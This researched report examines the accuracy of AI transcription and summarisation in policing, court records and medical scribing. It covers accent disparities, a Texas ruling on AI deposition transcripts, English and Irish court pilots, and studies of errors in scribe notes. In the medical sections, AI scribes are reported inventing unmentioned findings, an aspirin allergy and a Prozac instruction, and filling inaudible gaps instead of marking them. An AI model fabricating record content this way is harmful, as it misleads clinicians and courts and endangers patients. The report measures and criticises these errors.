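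In Britain, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried an AI tool that transcribed calls and drafted summaries and reports, then stopped using it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes the trial but does not explain why it ended. It lists risks of such tools, including lower accuracy when a victim is crying or has an unfamiliar accent. It also notes that officers are unlikely to remember a whole conversation well enough to correct the transcript, and that checking the transcript against the recording takes a long time.

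The person who would otherwise transcribe a recording is often not a certified court reporter. Harrington told the UK Parliament in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that experts are probably not involved in the vast majority of cases where recorded speech matters as evidence. Harrington's team used freedom of information requests to ask the 43 regional police forces of England and Wales about their interview transcripts. Several replied that the clerks who transcribe their interviews now also transcribe body-camera footage, phone recordings and audio from video doorbells. A fair test would therefore compare software with these clerks on the same recordings, checking both against a careful reference transcript. Reid and colleagues' study comes closest, but it used the human-edited version as the standard.

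### Accent and ethnicity

The best-known evidence on racial disparities in speech recognition dates from 2020 and is now mainly of historical interest. Allison Koenecke, who later led the *Careless Whisper* study, and colleagues tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average WER was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, according to a passage quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). This suggests that the main cause is pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

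Another older test suggests that the problem isn't limited to Black speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 results for four commercial systems. The average WER was 15 percent for white speakers, 20 percent for African Americans, 21 percent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 percent for Chicano speakers. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only four speakers, who read single words in a fixed phrase.

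Software has since become much more accurate for everyone, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of people across the United States reading from the same set of sentences. All nine had their highest error rate on Black speakers.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers |
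|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Qwen3-ASR was the most accurate model both for Black speakers and overall, but it made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. At its error rates, a transcript of a 6,000-word interview would contain about 510 errors for a Black suspect and 170 for a white one. Whisper's gap was too small to be statistically reliable, but mainly because Whisper did worse with white speakers. A police force that chose software only for its small gap could end up with worse transcripts for everyone, so it would need to compare the error rate for each group as well as the gap.

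Ginjala and colleagues also tested accents on a separate collection of read sentences. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 19 percent on Indian-accented English, compared with 17.6 percent for the much smaller Whisper-small. Half of the larger model's errors were extra words. Many of these were endless repetitions or harmless grammatical words, but about 9 percent changed the content. For example, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The five models built on pretrained language models inserted far fewer words on the same recordings.

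Silence in a recording can widen the gap in transcription accuracy between accents. When the researchers added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, while its rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Longer silences had a smaller effect. Police interviews are full of pauses, so a test on continuous speech could miss this problem.

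Newer transcription software doesn't reliably reduce differences in error rates between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate, usually that of people who speak English as a second language. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets. It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of these it widened again with the latest releases.

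Comparing only the worst accent in each set makes the gap look larger than it is for most speakers. The study still gives police forces a reason to repeat their tests whenever they change systems, because a newer system can be less accurate. On unscripted speech by Korean speakers of English, Meta's Omnilingual, released in November 2025, had an error rate 15.4 percentage points higher than NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released four months earlier.

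Part of the difficulty comes from specific dialect features. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined two of them in 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 speakers. One is shortening consonant groups at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes", and the other is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Shortened consonants mainly caused errors in the word itself, while a missing "is" or "are" had a larger effect on the error rate for the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of the same systems made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these features did not consistently shrink. One of the Philadelphia court reporters had trouble with the same missing "is" in "He a delivery man".

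British dialects cause similar errors. One of the men in the Bradford and Leicester recordings used the northern "I were" for "I was", and the software transcribed his "I were like- just messing about" as "I don't like just messing about", a standard English sentence with a different meaning.

Group averages also hide large differences between individuals. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) found that error rates for the 13 men ranged from 3.1 to 32.4 percent, with nine of them between 6 and 8.5 percent. The software did better with the nine men from Punjabi families than with the four from white British ("Anglo") families. This shows that a speaker's background alone can't predict the quality of a transcript, but there were too few speakers to show that Punjabi accents are easier for the software.

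The man with the worst transcript spoke quickly, pronounced many sounds indistinctly and often broke off or repeated words. The man with the best transcript also spoke quickly, but very clearly. Hesitation alone made little difference. The software correctly transcribed 93 percent of "uh"s and "um"s but only 30 to 56 percent of broken-off or repeated words, depending on the type. So a nervous suspect who keeps restarting words may get a much worse transcript than one who says "um" before every answer.

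## AI transcripts in place of a court reporter: a Texas ruling and an English pilot

In *Smith*, the AI transcript was only an aid for following the recording. On December 4, 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas ruled in an employment case that lawyers can use such a transcript as the written testimony itself, at least for depositions, even when no certified court reporter has taken the testimony down or checked it. In England and Wales, the government is studying whether its own AI tool could produce official transcripts of criminal proceedings.

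### A deposition recorded on Zoom

Patrick Hughey sued Reddico Construction for wrongful termination. His lawyer arranged to question a company representative, Ms. Redd, and announced that the recording would go through Skribe.ai, a company that sells transcription to litigators. On January 29, 2025, a notary swore in Ms. Redd and said that the parties had agreed to Skribe's terms of service. The lawyer recorded the deposition on Zoom. Skribe's software turned the video into text, and a human transcriptionist who was not a certified court reporter helped prepare the transcript. Ms. Redd then corrected it and certified that it was accurate.

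So the transcript was not purely automatic. In *In re Patrick Hughey*, Chief Justice Blacklock (2026) wondered whether "A.I." was an accurate label for the service or just "a buzzy way to market" speech-to-text software, but decided that it made no difference to the case.

Reddico could have brought its own stenographer to the deposition but didn't. When Hughey's lawyer scheduled three more depositions of the same kind, the company asked the trial court to stop them and forbid any use of the first transcript. It relied on section 154.101(f) of the Texas Government Code, which requires a certified shorthand reporter for "all depositions conducted in this state", with limited exceptions. It identified no errors in the transcript. Hughey relied on Rule 203.6(a) of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a party use a written transcription of a nonstenographic recording "to the same extent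 as a deposition taken by stenographic means".

The trial judge sided with Reddico on April 1, 2025, and struck the transcript. Hughey sought a writ of mandamus, which orders a judge to correct a clear error before the case ends. To get one, he also had to show that an ordinary appeal would not help him. The Court of Appeals, Ninth District of Texas, denied his request that May in *In Re Patrick Hughey v. the State of Texas* (2025). It noted that he could still play the video to the jury, and that the trial judge had left him two months before trial to hire a certified reporter to transcribe it. The court did not decide who was right about the statute.

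The Supreme Court viewed the appeal differently, because paying for a certified transcript would have ended the dispute and left Hughey with nothing to appeal. The court called the fight wasteful but said it raised a recurring issue of statewide importance. Deposition companies, trial lawyers and the two main reporters' associations, NCRA and AAERT, had sent it briefs or letters. Texas stenographers had been unhappy for some time. Torralva (2024), in *Court Reporters Say Texas Judicial Branch Certification Commission 'Turns a Blind Eye'*, described their complaint that the state regulator was ignoring AI deposition services. One reporter had taken the regulator to court.

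### Tape recorders and typists

The same court had dealt with a similar dispute over tape recorders in 1980. Cynthia Burr was suing her landlord, whom she accused of wrongfully taking her belongings. Her lawyer wanted to tape the landlord's deposition and have his own secretary, a notary, type it up. The trial judge, Frederick Shannon, ordered that a certified reporter take it instead. In *Burr v. Shannon* (1980), Justice Pope wrote for the Supreme Court that this order was wrong.

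The ruling depended on an exemption that would not have covered Skribe, which is an outside company. The rules already allowed depositions on tape, though they normally required a written version as well. A separate statute reserved the reporting of depositions mostly for certified reporters, but it exempted the parties, their lawyers and the full-time employees of either. Burr's lawyer could use his secretary because she worked for him full-time.

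Despite the 1980 result, the trial judge could still make orders protecting the parties and the witness, and Pope wrote that such an order "should be made when a non-certified reporter is used". If a judge did not require a written version, the rule required arrangements to keep the recorded testimony "intelligible, accurate and trustworthy".

Texas law later seemed to become stricter. According to *TX DM-0339*, a summary by the legal software company Ezel of a 1995 state attorney general opinion, a 1993 statute required a certified reporter at all depositions, with narrow exceptions. A lawyer could still videotape a deposition, but only if a stenographer transcribed it at the same time. The attorney general considered a court rule void to the extent that it let the parties skip the stenographer.

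In 2025, Reddico accepted that Hughey could record and use a video without a stenographer, and objected only to the written transcript. This position was awkward because the sentence in section 154.101(f) covers "all depositions", so a literal reading would rule out the video too. Blacklock noted that the provision seems at first glance to reach further than Reddico claimed.

### What the Texas ruling says about accuracy

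The court held that Texas law neither requires nor prohibits any particular method of transcribing a nonstenographic deposition, so lawyers may use "any reliable means of their choosing". The trial judge was therefore wrong to strike the transcript just because no certified reporter had prepared it. The Supreme Court granted the writ conditionally, which normally means it will issue the order only if the judge doesn't reverse that decision voluntarily.

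The court opens its opinion by stating that the case is not about whether AI transcripts are reliable or accurate. The justices did not test Skribe, and Reddico's motion had given the trial judge no reason to. The ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) correctly describes what the court permitted, but a vendor who quoted the ruling as proof of quality would be misusing it. The ruling also concerns depositions and does not replace the official reporter at a trial.

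An opponent who distrusts a transcript can still ask the trial court to act, and the judge can have a certified reporter transcribe the recording again if there is good cause. The objecting party has to show that the method or the transcript is unreliable. It isn't enough that a lawyer chose a software service. Lawyers who intentionally or recklessly use a transcript with a material error also risk severe sanctions from the court and the state bar. The justices had pointed to several existing safeguards at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Seem Hesitant To Ban AI Deposition Transcripts*.

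Under these safeguards, each side is likely to look for the errors that hurt it. Suppose Ms. Redd had said, "We did warn him", and the software had written, "We didn't warn him". Reddico would have a strong reason to notice, because the error suggests that it fired Hughey without warning. If the software had made the opposite mistake, Hughey's lawyer would have a reason to play the video. Having both sides check the transcript is an advantage of depositions over police interviews, where the suspect may not have a lawyer yet.

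The system works less well for errors that hurt neither side at the time. A wrong date may seem harmless until another witness gives a different one months later. An error about a coworker who isn't part of the lawsuit may never matter to anyone in the room. The threat of sanctions doesn't help much either, since a lawyer who hasn't noticed a mistake isn't using it intentionally, and it is debatable whether failing to play back several hours of video is reckless.

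Ms. Redd knew what she had meant to say, so her review of the transcript was a good way to catch certain errors. But she also represented one of the parties. Unlike a certified reporter, who has no stake in the answers, a witness in her position might be tempted to "correct" one that the software got right, and only the video could settle what she had said.

### Justice Transcribe and the hours it saves

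The English tool, Justice Transcribe, was first used for a less formal kind of record. Developed by the Ministry of Justice and HM Prison and Probation Service, it transcribes and summarizes meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. The government piloted it in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in England and Wales in February and March 2026. The Justice AI Unit's *AI Action Plan Explorer* says that over 12,000 officers have the tool and that it summarized more than 1.5 million meetings between October 7, 2025, and September 14, 2026.

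In *Productivity improvement* (October 14, 2026), the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, presents the tool as a practical example for other public bodies. Scottish Legal News's *England* reports the office's estimate that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. Officers told the government that they spent less time writing, kept better records and could engage better with the people they supervise.

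The published figures on time have different origins:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 75% less time spent on notes | Early results from the probation pilot |
| 10 minutes saved per meeting | A "broad operational assumption" by the probation service |
| About 200,000 hours saved by July 29, 2026 | The 10 minutes multiplied by 1.2 million meetings |
| 450,000 hours a year | An estimate of what the tool could save |

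The first figure comes from the Justice AI Unit, and the next two come from the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), released in August. The release calls the 200,000 hours an "illustrative estimate only" and includes a separate forecast, which it warns readers not to mistake for observed data.

The annual estimate is at least plausible in scale. The Ministry of Justice's earlier release, *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), counted over 800,000 meetings up to June 2. That implies about 400,000 more in the following eight weeks, or about 2.6 million a year at that pace. If the tool saved 10 minutes per meeting, the total would be around 430,000 hours. But that total depends on the 10-minute figure, and an officer who played back a 30-minute meeting to check the summary would lose three times as much time as the tool had saved.

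The August release gives no error rate, and the ministry says that its estimate of time saved doesn't account for "summary quality". The early pilot's other headline figure, a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5, is for usability and effectiveness. Officers can judge whether a tool is convenient, but they are less able to judge whether it dropped a sentence they have forgotten. The rating doesn't include the views of the people under supervision, who have the most to lose from a false record.

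Hilborne (September 2026) reported in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that social workers' use of these tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents", with "significant risks" for family justice. A social worker's note of a home visit can become evidence about whether a child should stay with a parent. Probation notes can similarly influence later decisions about risk, even though nobody writes them as court transcripts.

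### From judges' notes to Crown Court transcripts

Judges have also tried Justice Transcribe in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, a tribunal that hears appeals against immigration decisions. The tool transcribes hearings live and turns them into case notes and other documents. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* reports less administrative work and faster preparation of decisions, and calls the transcription "accurate" without giving a figure.

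In that pilot, an AI transcript replaces the judge's own notes. No judge can write down every word while also listening and asking questions, so even an imperfect transcript may record more than the notes did. By contrast, people use transcripts from the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases, to find out exactly what somebody said. Contracted companies currently produce those transcripts for a fee.

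On April 14, 2026, the government announced research on whether Justice Transcribe could do this work. HM Courts & Tribunals Service leads the study and, according to the Law Society Gazette, will test the tool's accuracy. Sir Brian Leveson had recommended exploring AI transcripts in his review of the criminal courts. The existing transcription contracts come up for renewal in 2027, according to Canadian Lawyer's *His Majesty's Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service*, so the study could affect what the government buys.

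The Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* refers to "required accuracy standards" but doesn't specify them. Courts minister Sarah Sackman has said that AI must meet the high standards human professionals currently achieve, according to Digital Watch's *MoJ explores AI for criminal court transcripts*. These aims are sensible, but contractors may not achieve the accuracy their contracts require. Philadelphia's court reporters were all supposed to be at least 95 percent accurate, but none reached that level in the test with African American English.

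A fair study would therefore score the contractors' transcripts and the software's against the same recordings. Those recordings would need to include crying witnesses, bad microphones and a range of accents, and the scoring would need to separate errors that change the evidence from those that don't. The study should probably also record how long people spend correcting the drafts. In a written answer on March 9, 2026, the minister said the department had not published an estimate of how much time AI transcription would save across the courts (Sackman, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026).

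Lawyers mostly welcomed the study, with conditions. In the New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026), Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, asks how the government will verify accuracy and protect recordings of closed hearings. Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants the courts to keep the audio so that people can check the transcripts against it. He also asks for an assessment of fairness and staff training needs.

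### A published test from Ireland

The Irish courts have released more information about accuracy. Their Courts Service tested a €170,000 system, the DAR AI Assistant, on recordings from courthouses across the country, partly because it worried about strong accents and local expressions. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports 585 word errors in more than 30,000 words checked by hand. The Courts Service gave the word error rate as 2.2 percent, slightly higher than the rate of just under 2 percent that those counts imply.

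This error rate is good for real courtrooms and within the 5 percent that NCRA's exam allows. It is also well below the 5 to 12 percent that the best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard scored on spontaneous speech, although the recordings differ too much for a strict comparison. Poor audio caused far more problems than regional accents, which suggests that a court with a limited budget might gain more from better microphones than from better software.

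Even a 2.2 percent error rate would put nearly 1,000 errors in the transcript of a five-hour sitting, which contains 45,000 words if people speak at about 150 words a minute. Many would be trivial. The reported figures don't show how many errors changed a witness's meaning, or how many the courts' usual transcription companies would have made on the same recordings.

Based on its own test, the Courts Service plans only a limited use of the transcripts. In a small live pilot, judges and staff will use them to find passages in long recordings, and they should check the text against the audio before relying on it. The system isn't meant to replace the outside transcribers. The error rate matters less for searching, because a judge looking for testimony about a red van can find the passage if the software gets "van" right once, and can then listen to the witness. But if the software missed the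 word every time, the search would find nothing, and the judge might wrongly conclude that nobody had mentioned a van.

### Cost, shortages and hearings without a record

The argument for AI transcripts is strongest where people would otherwise have no transcript. In England, a Crown Court transcript can cost hundreds or thousands of pounds and take weeks to arrive. Some victims want one because they could not bear to follow the trial or need to understand why it ended as it did. Charlotte Schreurs, a survivor who founded the campaign Open Justice For All, also argues that transcripts make the courts more accountable. From spring 2027, victims in Crown Court cases will be able to get the judge's sentencing remarks for free, but those remarks don't contain the evidence, and there are none if the defendant is acquitted.

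In the United States, the problem is often a lack of reporters. At a California Supreme Court hearing in June 2026, two legal nonprofits called the state's shortage a "crisis", according to Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*. They wanted low-income people in civil cases to have a right to electronic recording when no live reporter was available.

The lack of a record can decide an appeal, because appeal judges did not hear the witnesses and normally depend on the record to learn what happened. Suppose a mother asks for a protective order and the judge refuses to let her describe the latest threat. If nobody recorded the hearing, she may have only her memory of the refusal to set against the other side's account. A recording would prove the refusal, and even a machine transcript with an error in every fifty words would probably show it clearly enough.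 That transcript should be compared with having no record, since she would not have had a perfect transcript anyway.

But the nonprofits asked for recordings, not for AI. A shortage of reporters is a reason to record hearings, because a recording preserves the testimony even if nobody transcribes it for a year. The main argument for software is that it can then draft a transcript of every hearing at little extra cost, while a human transcriber has to be paid for each one. A court could therefore agree to record everything and still require a person to check the transcripts that go to an appeal court.

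Cost matters in depositions too. Hughey complained that the trial court's order had destroyed his right to litigate "in an effective and cost-conscious manner". He was an individual suing a company, and a cheaper transcript can help such a person question more witnesses. The company can save money the same way. Whichever side does so, its opponent has to spend time or money looking for errors, and an opponent without a lawyer may not be able to.

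Cheap transcripts could also displace better records made by court reporters. If a court can get an automatic transcript of every hearing, its budget office may see little reason to hire reporters, even where qualified people are available. The Californian proposal would limit this risk, because it applied only when no live reporter could attend. The Irish plan limits it by restricting what people may use the automatic transcript for.

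### Who answers for a machine transcript?

A certified reporter puts their name to the whole transcript and can be punished for doing the job badly. Under the Texas statute in *Burr*, a state committee tested reporters, heard complaints about them, and could penalize them or take away their certificates. The statute also made it a crime to work as a shorthand reporter without a certificate. A court can question a reporter about an error, and a regulator can stop that reporter from working. Neither can do this to a speech recognizer, although the company that sells it may be liable under contract or other law.

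In Hughey's case, several people were each responsible for part of the process. The notary swore in the witness. The transcriptionist helped with the text, and Ms. Redd corrected and certified it. Hughey's lawyer chose the service and risked sanctions for misusing the result. Unlike a certified reporter, none of them was both independent of the parties and responsible for the accuracy of every page.

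This gap existed before AI. The secretary in *Burr* worked for one side's lawyer, and the court accepted her as a typist anyway. It relied on the trial judge to protect the other side, much as the 2026 ruling does. But a secretary can type only so many depositions and will remember something about the ones she typed, while a service like Skribe can process thousands, and an error in one software update could affect all of them. It would be reasonable for a court to ask which software version produced a disputed transcript, and for the vendor to keep a record of it.

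A recording is better evidence of what somebody said than a certified transcript, and a court that could have only one would usually be safer with the recording. The transcript in *Carter* was certified but wrong, and the judge in *Smith* found the error by listening to the recording. In the 1983 comparison of stenographers with tape recorders, the tapes exposed important errors in certified transcripts.

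However, a recording helps only if somebody plays it. Readers of a certified transcript know that someone has taken responsibility for the text, so they don't each have to start from the audio. Without a certificate, a judge with a 300-page transcript must either trust it or spend a day or more listening. The recording may also be unclear at the disputed passage, and by then it is too late to ask the witness to repeat the answer.

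A court can get most of both benefits by keeping the recording and having an independent person check the software's draft against the whole recording, mark what is inaudible, and sign the transcript. That person need not know shorthand, and the Texas ruling doesn't prevent lawyers from paying for such a check. The check would use up part of the saving, because listening to a five-hour hearing takes about five hours. It would be excessive for a transcript that people use only to search a recording, where a clear "uncertified" label should be enough.

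Checking a transcript against the recording is most valuable to readers who can't do it themselves. Two companies with lawyers and a copy of the video can dispute a doubtful sentence, but a victim who receives a free Crown Court transcript without the audio can't tell whether the witness said those words or the software made an error.

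## AI medical scribes: Ontario's audit and the error studies

A court transcript has to contain nearly every word, but a clinical note should leave out most of the conversation. An AI scribe therefore has to select what matters as well as transcribe it correctly. Two good doctors would select differently, so AI scribes are harder to score than speech recognizers.

### Ontario's test of 20 products

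In April 2025, Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, set up a list of approved AI scribes that doctors, therapists and other health professionals could buy. It had sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations to run through its product, and medical professionals had checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that these evaluators found errors in notes from all 20 approved products.

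| Error | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9 of 20 | "No masses found", or an order for blood tests, when nobody had mentioned either |
| Alteration | 12 of 20 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Omission | 17 of 20 in at least one consultation, 6 of 20 in both | Key details of the patient's mental health problems |

A doctor writes "no masses found" after checking a patient for lumps. Here the AI scribe's note includes that reassuring result even though no one checked, so the next doctor may see no reason to check either.

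Omission was the most common error if a failure in even one of two consultations counts. The audit's chart uses the stricter count of 6, which makes omission look like the least common.

These figures count products with errors, so a product that invented one blood test counts the same as one that made up half a treatment plan. Two recordings are also too few to estimate how often any product fails. The vendors produced the notes without the evaluators watching. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, so errors may be more common in practice. On the other hand, the products date from April 2025 or earlier, and Supply Ontario doesn't appear to have asked clinicians to write notes from the same recordings for comparison.

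### Four percent for accuracy

Supply Ontario scored vendors out of 530 points. The accuracy of their notes was worth 20 points, or 4 percent, while their presence in Ontario, such as local partnerships and the location of their headquarters, was worth 159, or 30 percent. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. To be approved, a vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified.

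The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias controls, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, replying that they were appropriate in combination with the mandatory criteria from an earlier stage. At that stage, however, vendors only had to attest that their products met the requirements. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future, although it cited only security and privacy as the reason. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations and to require the results of bias tests, where it had previously asked vendors only to describe their safeguards.

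A minimum score for accuracy would probably do more good than a higher weight, because with weighting alone a vendor can still make up for low accuracy with points from other criteria. Court reporters' exams have such a minimum.

### Three products in 2026

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent products in more detail. The researchers gave three unnamed commercial scribes the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves and planted traps in 30 of them.

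They confirmed at least one error in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent. The traps did not inflate this figure, since 18 percent of notes from the consultations with traps had errors, compared with 43 percent of notes from the British recordings, the highest share. The share of notes with errors ranged from 21 to 42 percent across the three products, but the researchers don't rank them, partly because the best-scoring one worked from a written transcript and the other two from audio.

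| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy |
| A patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| A clinician on the phone explains that they can't examine a rash | A physical examination that describes the rash |
| A clinician mentions a thumb splint, then immediately corrects this to a wrist brace | "Thumb spica applied", meaning the thumb splint |
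| A patient's name is inaudible | "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |

The aspirin error is perhaps the most dangerous, because doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack and a false record of an allergy could stop them. The error also breaks the duty to mark what is unclear, because the scribe filled the gap instead, much as Whisper does during pauses.

Some of these errors would be less likely in a hospital. The products had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex. They also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date based on the day of the test. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with errors falls to 24.8 percent.

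### How AI models counted the errors

Fox and colleagues used language models to check 565 notes against their transcripts, because a team of doctors could not easily have checked them all a dozen times. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. In each of the first eleven searches it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors, about 24 per note. The same model rated the importance of each, and the researchers dropped the least important, which left 5,898.

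Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. A candidate counted as an error if both models kept it, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This left 618 candidates. Several searches could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors.

The 31.3 percent figure depends heavily on those instructions. For 115 of the notes, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor. It kept 79 percent of the candidates, compared with 9.3 percent under the strict instruction.

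| Judge | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 27.8% |
| Both models plus the tiebreaker, strict | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 96.5% |

The paper's title could therefore have been "one note in two" or "nearly every note", with the same notes from the same products.

Two clinicians checked small samples of the results. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. The researchers had also mixed in 13 possible errors that looked important but that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real. Either the models rejected many genuine errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to confirm, and the study's results don't show which.

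Models are also better at spotting false text than missing text. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues found that AI judges could usually tell a note with added or altered facts from a clean one, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. In the main study, the models confirmed 25 percent of the suspected inventions and only 6 percent of the suspected omissions. Omissions made up 23 percent of the confirmed errors, and the true share is probably higher.

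The researchers work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they gain if buyers decide that scribes need more evaluation. They used none of its products in the study and have published their instructions, the confirmed errors and the software. Repeating the analysis would cost about $530 in model fees. However, the vendors' terms kept them from publishing the notes, so outsiders can't check the errors without generating new notes.

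### Why published error rates differ so much

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found a much higher error rate than Fox and colleagues, and a different mix of errors. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident read the doctor's part aloud and a researcher read the patient's, with one of two commercial scribes running. The residents then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes, spread over 31 of them (70 percent). The researchers submitted the paper in August 2024, so both products are at least that old.

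| Error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 (83%) | 33 (54%) |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 (6%) | 15 (25%) |
| Wrong information | 4 (6%) | 6 (10%) |
| Addition | 3 (4%) | 7 (11%) |

The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but product B organized or selected information poorly four times as often as product A. A clinic that compared only the totals would miss this difference.

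Part of the gap between 31 and 70 percent may come from the age of the products, but much of it probably comes from different definitions of an error. Biro and colleagues counted true but unhelpful statements as errors, such as a note's emphasis on steroid injections that were unimportant to the visit. Fox and colleagues' models usually rejected complaints of this kind. Definitions also differ on whether an inference is an error. If a patient mentions taking metformin and the note lists diabetes, one reviewer may consider the diagnosis invented and another may consider it a sensible conclusion. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which accepting reasonable inferences cut the share of notes with errors from 35.2 to 9.1 percent.

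The measured error rate also depends on who checks the notes. Biro and colleagues' residents had just read the script aloud, which made it easier to notice what was missing. In another vendor's study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of the same notes. Ten clinicians who judged whether suspected errors were genuine also agreed only weakly with one another, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.24 out of 1.

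Simulated visits can make AI scribes look better or worse than they are. Actors and people reading from a script usually speak clearly and take turns, which helps the software. But researchers who have the script can find every omission, whereas after a real visit the doctor often grades the draft from memory. That may be why physicians who graded drafts from their own visits in a 2024 pilot found omissions in only 18 percent of them.

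Error rates also depend on the unit counted, as they did with Whisper's hallucinations. Fox and colleagues cite a study, also from a vendor, in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI notes. If errors were independent, about 36 percent of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in bad notes, so the true share would be lower, but a product with errors in 1.47 percent of sentences may be similar in quality to one with errors in 31 percent of notes.

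This makes it hard for buyers to use vendors' error rates. NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to get the error rate from the supplier, but according to Fox and colleagues it doesn't provide a standard for measuring it. One vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2 percent of the relevant information, but it counted information as missing only if the omission was a major or critical problem. Buyers would learn more by testing several products on the same recordings with the same judges.

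### How one note can pass and fail

Suppose a patient says that penicillin once gave her a rash and swollen lips. The AI scribe records this in the note's description of an old throat infection but leaves the allergy section blank.

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues' strict models | No omission, because the fact is in the note |
| A method that requires each fact in a particular section | Omission |
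| Biro and colleagues' categories | Misplaced text |
| A 50-point quality score | Perhaps a point off for organization |

A doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic will probably check the allergy section and miss an allergy recorded only in the story of an old infection. The method that requires the allergy to appear in a particular section is therefore most useful here, but it would be too strict for details that doctors don't look up, such as the patient's job.

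Fox and colleagues had a model review 40 suspected omissions that had failed their test. Ten had failed because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

### Which omissions do harm

A scribe should leave a patient's complaint about parking out of the note. Of the 40 rejected omissions in Fox and colleagues' review, the model classified 17 as too unimportant to count and 9 as unnecessary in that type of note.

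An omission does harm if someone who relies on the note would have acted differently with the missing fact. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the clinician's advice but left out the diagnosis. If the patient came back with worse pain, the next doctor wouldn't know from the note what the first clinician had suspected or why they had given that advice. One of the three products often left out diagnoses, with both templates the researchers tried.

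Whether an omission matters also depends on who uses the note. Some notes left out a clinician's instruction to stay off work. Another doctor might never need that record, but the patient would if an employer disputed the absence.

In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, warned about errors in the notes and letters that scribes produce. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four cases:

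- A patient learned that they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", and the scribe had dropped the first word.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed it nor mentioned it.

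A scoring program would count the missing "null" as a single deletion, although losing it reversed the result. Doctors more often write "no evidence of" than "null", so a system that favors likely phrases may be more prone to lose the word. The report doesn't establish whether the error arose in the speech recognition or the summary.

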